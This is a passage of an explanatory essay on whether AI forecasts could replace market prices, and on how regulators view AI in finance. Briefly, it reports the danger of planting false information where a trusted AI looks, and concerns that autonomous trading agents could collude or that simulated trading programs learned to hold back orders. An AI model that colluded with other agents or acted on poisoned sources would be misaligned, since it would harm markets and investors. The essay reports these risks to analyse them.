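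She also needs someone to trade with. If most people consult the AI instead of trading, there might be only 60 contracts for sale, too few to be worth her while even if she is certain. If people trust the AI enough to sell her any number at 20p, she can make a lot of money, but the price will stay at 80p, so nobody else will learn what she knows.

The AI's owner could address this by publishing the evidence behind each forecast, as FutureSearch's system does. Dina could then check whether the list includes the late machine instead of guessing. The owner could also pay for tips according to how much they improve the forecast, for example £1,000 times the reduction in its squared error. Dina wouldn't need anyone to trade with, and if the AI has missed the delay, an honest report of 30% would earn her £250 on average, while an exaggerated report of 0% would earn her £160.

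The owner would also have to charge people whose reports made the forecast worse, or it would receive thousands of hopeful guesses. The tipsters would then be betting against the owner, as traders bet against the sponsor in the subsidised markets described earlier. The scheme works only for questions with a clear answer and, like a market, it won't deter a liar who has more to gain elsewhere, such as a contractor hiding the delay to keep a £10 million contract. A comment on Astral Codex Ten raises the related danger that somebody could plant false information where a trusted AI is known to look. If people still bet on the outcome, anyone who spotted the lie could profit from correcting it.

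### Forecasts made from prices

Today's AI forecasters also depend on market prices directly, and ForecastBench's basic models were of little use without them.

In the earlier example, averaging a price that was typically wrong by 10 percentage points with an AI forecast that was wrong by 12 cut the error to about 8. If informed traders leave because everyone consults the AI, and the price's typical error doubles to 20, the average will be wrong by about 12, which is hardly better than the AI forecast alone. Giving the price less weight would help, but even the best possible weights would only reduce the error to about 10.

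A price that only repeats the AI's forecast is more misleading than one that is just noisy. Suppose the AI starts at 50%, finds evidence that raises its forecast to 80%, and the market price then rises to match. If the AI treats that price as independent evidence, it will raise its forecast to 94% without any new information.

Ova further argues that an AI planner would learn what people want from records of what they bought with limited money. Abolishing prices would end those records. This applies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example, since Walmart's sales data show which customers thought the ice cream was worth its price. Ova presents this as an argument rather than a theorem, and concedes that a way to discover people's preferences without making them pay would defeat it.

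The argument is strong for consumer goods, whose value depends on what people want. It is weaker for events such as an election or a factory opening, because forecasts of them can be checked against the outcome. An AI that got its facts from reports, sensors and interviews could in principle forecast such events well without seeing a price, though current systems have not shown that they can.

### Who gets what

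Forecasting a shortage doesn't determine who goes without. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, and the higher price leaves it to the manufacturers who can't easily switch to another metal. An AI could predict the shortage perfectly, but without a higher price, every manufacturer would still want the same amount of tin. If the AI's owner asked who needed it most, each manufacturer would have a reason to claim that it did.

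Something other than money will ration the goods if the price can't rise. Ova uses a simple formula for the queue that forms when a planner holds a price down:

waiting time = (price that would clear the market − fixed price) / value of an hour

If the planner fixes a product's price at £6 when it would sell for £10, customers who value their time at £8 an hour will queue for half an hour to buy it. Each customer still gives up £10 in money and time, but the £4 worth of time goes to nobody, so it gives producers no incentive to make more.

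An AI could avoid the queue by setting prices as Lange proposed, and it would probably find the right ones faster than his planning board. People would still use those prices to decide what to buy, so the AI would replace only the bargaining that produces them. For shares, if the AI's owner publishes a price but won't trade at it, the price is only an opinion. If the owner has to trade at that price, it becomes a market maker, and people like Dina will trade with it whenever they know something the AI doesn't.

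### What a forecast could take over

Forecasts could most easily replace the odds on public events, where readers want a probability and don't need to own anything. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) describes how its author cancelled a trip in February 2020 because of COVID forecasts on Metaculus, which isn't a market. The article counts $1.25 billion of trading in markets that help people interpret news, but 85% of it was on American interest rates, which economists and futures markets already predict. A chatbot can also explain its forecast and answer follow-up questions, such as whether the reader should change their plans.

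The quality of such forecasts will probably vary by subject. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment expects AI to do very well where data are plentiful and conditions are stable, but is less sure about geopolitics and policy. The company has a commercial interest in that doubt because it sells human forecasts on those subjects, but they also give AI the fewest past cases to learn from.

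Astral Codex Ten expects prediction markets to survive for a different reason: to settle disagreements between AIs. If one AI predicts that a president will do well and another predicts the opposite, people can trust whichever has won more money from its rivals, or use the market price instead of choosing between them. Because AI forecasts are cheap, hundreds of AIs could bet on each question. They would improve the price much less if they made similar mistakes. Scored tournaments can rank AIs without any betting, but a market rewards anyone who knows something that all the AIs have missed.

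Company managers could get from AI forecasts some of the information they now get from share prices, such as how well a rival's product is likely to sell. They would still need a market to raise money by issuing shares. The AI could estimate what the shares were worth, but investors would have to decide whether to buy them at that price, and they would bear the loss if the estimate was wrong.

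## What regulators fear and what they have done

Regulators have published many reports and speeches on AI in finance, most of them about crashes, cyberattacks and failing suppliers. They have said much less about whether prices will still combine what different people know. They also tend to treat three worries as one, though each needs a different remedy.

Many trading firms may depend on the same few suppliers of models, data and computing. If a company that rents computers to 200 of them has an outage, all 200 stop trading at once, even if they disagree about every share. A few firms may also forecast far better than everyone else, so other traders lose money to them and perhaps leave the market, even without an outage. And many firms may act alike, which pushes prices away from value when they share a mistake.

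Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Giving every firm the best forecaster would end the leader's advantage but make the firms' mistakes more alike. Having more suppliers limits the damage from a breakdown, but does little about shared mistakes if models from different companies are as similar as Ross and colleagues found.

### The official case, from 2020 to 2026

*Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), by Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey, set out much of the case for concern shortly before Gensler became chair of the SEC. Gensler and Bailey expected deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, to make finance more uniform, because firms would train similar models on the same data and hire people who had learned the same methods. They also expected firms to rely more on the same suppliers. They reasoned from how the technology works and did not measure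 its effect on trading.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, listed reliance on a few suppliers and correlated trading as separate dangers in a November 2024 report, alongside cyberattacks and badly governed models. The Board had little data on how firms used AI, and its October 2025 follow-up was mostly about how regulators could collect more.

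The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI's share of patent applications on algorithmic trading had risen from 19% in 2017 to over 50% in every year since 2020. Investment funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took more than a year. Several of the AI funds traded even more than usual in the turmoil of March 2020. But patents don't measure how much AI is used in trading, and AI funds are a tiny part of the market. The IMF also had good news for price discovery. Since 2017, the direction in which American share prices moved in the first 15 seconds after the Federal Reserve published its minutes had matched their direction after 15 minutes more often than in earlier years.

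The IMF also expected AI to move more trading to hedge funds and other firms that are less visible to regulators. This is about as close as the official reports come to discussing the worry that a few firms will far outperform the rest.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, concentrates on shared mistakes. If widely used models have the same weakness, many firms could misjudge and misprice the same risk. The Bank described this as a possibility and did not report a case in which it had happened.

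Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, has become more worried about AI in markets. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he feared that trading programs that estimate value could make markets "more brittle and highly correlated", and that those that study other traders' orders could learn to amplify shocks (quoted in Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told a committee of MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Simulations by Dou and colleagues give some support to the fear of collusion.

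Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in a June speech that trading agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She asked whether markets need a kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a meltdown. But she cited evidence that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for "lower-risk operational tasks, such as research".

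Research is a low-risk task for the firm because a bad report doesn't directly trigger a trade, but it may be the riskiest task for price discovery because it can lead a thousand investors to the same wrong valuation.

### How much trading AI does on its own

The best figures on adoption come from a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, published in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the detailed questions on AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results.

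| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Act within rules set beforehand | 46% |
| Act alone, except that a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement | 2% |

At most 9% of firms expected to use agents within the next year for tasks such as executing trades. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a November Financial Times article, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades by itself. The Financial Policy Committee judged in November that important parts of the financial system made only limited use of agents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

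The industry is right that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is still rare. But the survey's 2% is a share of firms, about two of 105, and doesn't measure how much trading those firms do. A few firms can do a large part of the trading in a market, as high-frequency traders did in the E-mini market around the time of the 2010 flash crash.

The rarity of autonomous trading makes AI agents less likely to collude or cause a flash crash, but it doesn't prevent shared mistakes. Fund managers who each approve a purchase on the same AI's advice push up the price just as programs would. For this risk, the 80% of firms whose agents support human decisions therefore matter more than the 2%, although many of those decisions have nothing to do with trading.

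### Duties on firms that trade by program

The European Union has had detailed rules on algorithmic trading since 2018, and Britain kept them when it left. A firm must test each program before using it, limit the size and price of its orders, monitor its trading in real time, and have a kill switch that cancels all its open orders at once. High-frequency firms must also keep a record of every order, including cancelled ones.

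American rules put more of the burden on brokers, who must check orders for size, price and the customer's credit before they reach an exchange. These rules were already in force on 1 August 2012, when faulty software at the broker Knight Capital made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customers' orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. A working limit or a kill switch used quickly would have prevented most of the loss, so these duties suit a program that goes wrong by itself.

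They are much less suited to programs that go wrong together. Suppose 50 funds may each sell up to £50 million of a share, and one AI model's pessimistic report leads each to sell £40 million. Every fund is within its limit, but together they are selling £2 billion of a share that might normally trade £500 million a day. The EU's compulsory stress test has the same gap. A firm has to show that its systems can handle twice the largest number of messages they received in the past six months. This tests whether the systems can survive a busy day, but not how other firms will react to the firm's orders. Circuit breakers apply to the whole market, but only after the price has moved a long way.

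The Financial Stability Board has since drawn up 12 practices for using AI responsibly. According to Business Quarter, they cover subjects including management oversight, testing and incident handling. The practices again concern what each firm does with its own systems.

The industry argues that rules of this kind are enough because they apply to any technology. A firm that disrupts a market is responsible whether it used a spreadsheet or a language model, and a rule written for this year's models could be out of date by next year. The Bank held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, and most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, according to a letter reposted by RegAlert. Those firms have an interest in fewer rules, and the groups did not include hedge funds, which are more likely to trade on a superior forecast. Still, nobody has shown that a specific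 new rule would have prevented a real loss caused by AI trading.

British regulators used to give much the same answer. Seers points out in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* that Breeden's speech may have marked a change of direction. Breeden said that the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that expecting a person to check every action was unrealistic. The FCA is more hesitant. Its *Mills Review* accepts that as firms delegate more to AI, the danger shifts from harm within one firm to harm across the system, but it advises against rushing to write rules. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes an FCA statement from June that in some areas "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore".

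### The SEC's proposal on predictive analytics

As SEC chair, Gensler often warned that many firms could come to rely on the same model, and in 2023 he told the Financial Times that an AI-driven financial crisis was "nearly unavoidable" without regulation. But the best-known attempt at a new rule, which the SEC proposed that July, dealt with conflicts of interest between firms and their customers, not reliance on a shared model.

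For example, a trading app might use AI to work out which notifications make a customer trade more often, because the app earns money from each trade. The SEC's proposal would have required brokers and investment advisers to find such conflicts of interest and eliminate their effect, rather than just disclose them. The industry objected that the proposal defined the technology so broadly that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others.

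The rule could have affected prices only indirectly. Customers would have benefited from making fewer pointless trades, but smaller losses by noise traders might have made research slightly less profitable. The rule would not have limited how many firms used the same model or how far one firm could get ahead of the others.

### Oversight of suppliers

Regulators have acted most on firms' dependence on suppliers, and their firmest data also concern it. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems firms considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, according to ifeng.com (凤凰网), and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026)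 also warns of heavy reliance on a small group of suppliers.

Concentration in computing is different from concentration in opinions, because two funds can rent computers from the same company and run models that disagree, or use different companies to run the same model. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that in the previous survey, from 2024, the top three suppliers of each kind made up 73% of the cloud suppliers that firms named, 44% of model suppliers and 33% of data suppliers. Model suppliers were therefore much less concentrated than cloud suppliers, at least before agents became common.

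The EU can supervise suppliers directly under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. In November 2025 its regulators named 19 companies as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list. Britain has had similar powers since January 2025, but the Treasury has to designate each company. It had designated none by April 2026, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. The committee wanted the main AI and cloud suppliers designated by the end of the year. In the United States, bank regulators can examine companies that provide certain services to banks, but that power does not extend to a hedge fund's suppliers.

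Supervision of this kind makes a breakdown less likely. If it leads suppliers to protect their models from tampering, it may also reduce the danger from false news, which moved the whole market in Kohli's simulation. But a supplier can run a secure service that never fails and still give every customer the same mistaken forecast.

### Simulated markets and missing data

The Treasury Committee also called for AI-specific stress tests. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Bank rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. It agreed that stress tests are useful, but promised only to include AI in its existing scenarios and cyber exercises.

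BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) is the closest thing to a test of trading agents. The Bank for International Settlements launched this simulated market in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models act as portfolio managers, and the researchers compare their choices with those of programs that follow fixed rules. They want to find out what makes the models' decisions similar and whether this similarity amplifies a shock. According to the project summary, they will also test ways to change the agents' behaviour. Breeden has suggested building public goals, such as stability, into the agents' objectives.

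Such a simulation can show that one model's agents all sell after the same news. How much this matters in a real market depends on how many firms use that model, which regulators mostly don't know. The British survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* notes, and firms described their own systems. The Bank and the FCA present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, and a hedge fund with an unusually good forecaster has good reason not to take part.

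Existing trading records don't show which traders rely on the same AI model. In the EU, trade reports include a code for the program that made each decision, but every firm chooses its own codes. If one fund reports "A17" and another reports "X3", the codes don't show whether both programs get valuations from the same language model. If a person makes the decision after reading an AI's report, the record identifies only the person.

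In 2015 the CFTC, an American regulator, proposed requiring some trading firms to keep their programs' source code available for it to inspect. Firms protested that the code was their most valuable secret, and the CFTC abandoned the plan in 2020. A list of the outside models each firm uses, with the versions and the amounts traded based on their output, would be less sensitive and more useful for detecting shared mistakes. But many firms would struggle to compile one if only a quarter of them understand their suppliers' systems well.

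### Why a better forecast is generally not insider dealing

Insider dealing law usually gives regulators no reason to stop an AI firm that wins by analysing public records better than anyone else. European and British law defines inside information as precise, unpublished information about a company or its securities that would be likely to affect their price significantly. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation adds that research and estimates based on public data "should not per se be regarded as inside information". Under the FCA's guidance, information that someone could obtain by analysing public material can count as public even if the analysis takes above-average money or expertise. A superhuman AI is an extreme case of such expertise, but the guidance sets no upper limit.

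American law reaches a similar result on different grounds. It treats insider dealing as a kind of fraud, which requires someone to have broken a duty, such as an employee's duty to keep an employer's secrets. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), a printer's employee had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents that left the names blank, and had bought shares in the targets. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the sellers. Courts would probably convict him today for misusing information that belonged to the printer's clients, but an advantage over other traders is still not illegal in itself.

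The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox is a good economic reason to let traders profit from better analysis. But whether they can legally trade on a fact may depend on how they learned it. Suppose a manufacturer is about to lose its largest customer. An AI that infers this from shipping records and job advertisements can trade on it. An investor who hears it from one of the customer's employees may be breaking the law by trading on it, depending on the country and on whether the employee was allowed to tell anyone. The law therefore gives investors a reason besides lower cost to prefer AI analysis to asking people questions.

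An AI company would lose this protection if it traded on what its users typed. If a lawyer pasted a confidential merger agreement into a chatbot, and the AI company's trading arm used it to buy shares in the target, that would be insider dealing in Europe and very likely in the United States. The law is less clear if the company traded after noticing only that thousands of analysts had suddenly begun asking about the same firm.

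### Problems that existing rules barely touch

A lawful forecasting advantage can still drive away other traders, and regulators have few ways to keep them. EU rules require firms that make markets by algorithm to sign an agreement with the exchange and to quote prices for at least half of its trading hours. This discourages market makers from withdrawing when trading gets difficult, but the duty lapses in exceptional conditions. It also doesn't prevent a firm that keeps losing to a better forecaster from giving up market making altogether.

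Firms whose programs learn to hold back their orders would be hard to prosecute. A firm breaks no rule by trading less than it could, and competition law generally treats similar behaviour as a cartel only if the firms had some agreement or contact. The simulated programs had neither. A regulator would have to change the law or make it harder for programs to infer one another's trades.

Regulators have given even less attention to the incentive to look for new facts, though one recent change affects it. From 2018, EU rules made fund managers pay for investment research separately from trading, and many cut their research budgets. In 2024 Britain let them combine the two payments again, partly to encourage more research on smaller companies. This makes research easier to pay for, but it doesn't favour looking for new facts, for example by visiting a supplier, over producing another AI summary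 of the published accounts.

Regulators could instead require companies to publish more, so that prices depended less on private research. That would help with facts a company knows and can report, such as the loss of a large customer, but not with facts it doesn't know or would rather not notice. It could also backfire by discouraging private research, as in Ruiz-Buforna and colleagues' laboratory market.
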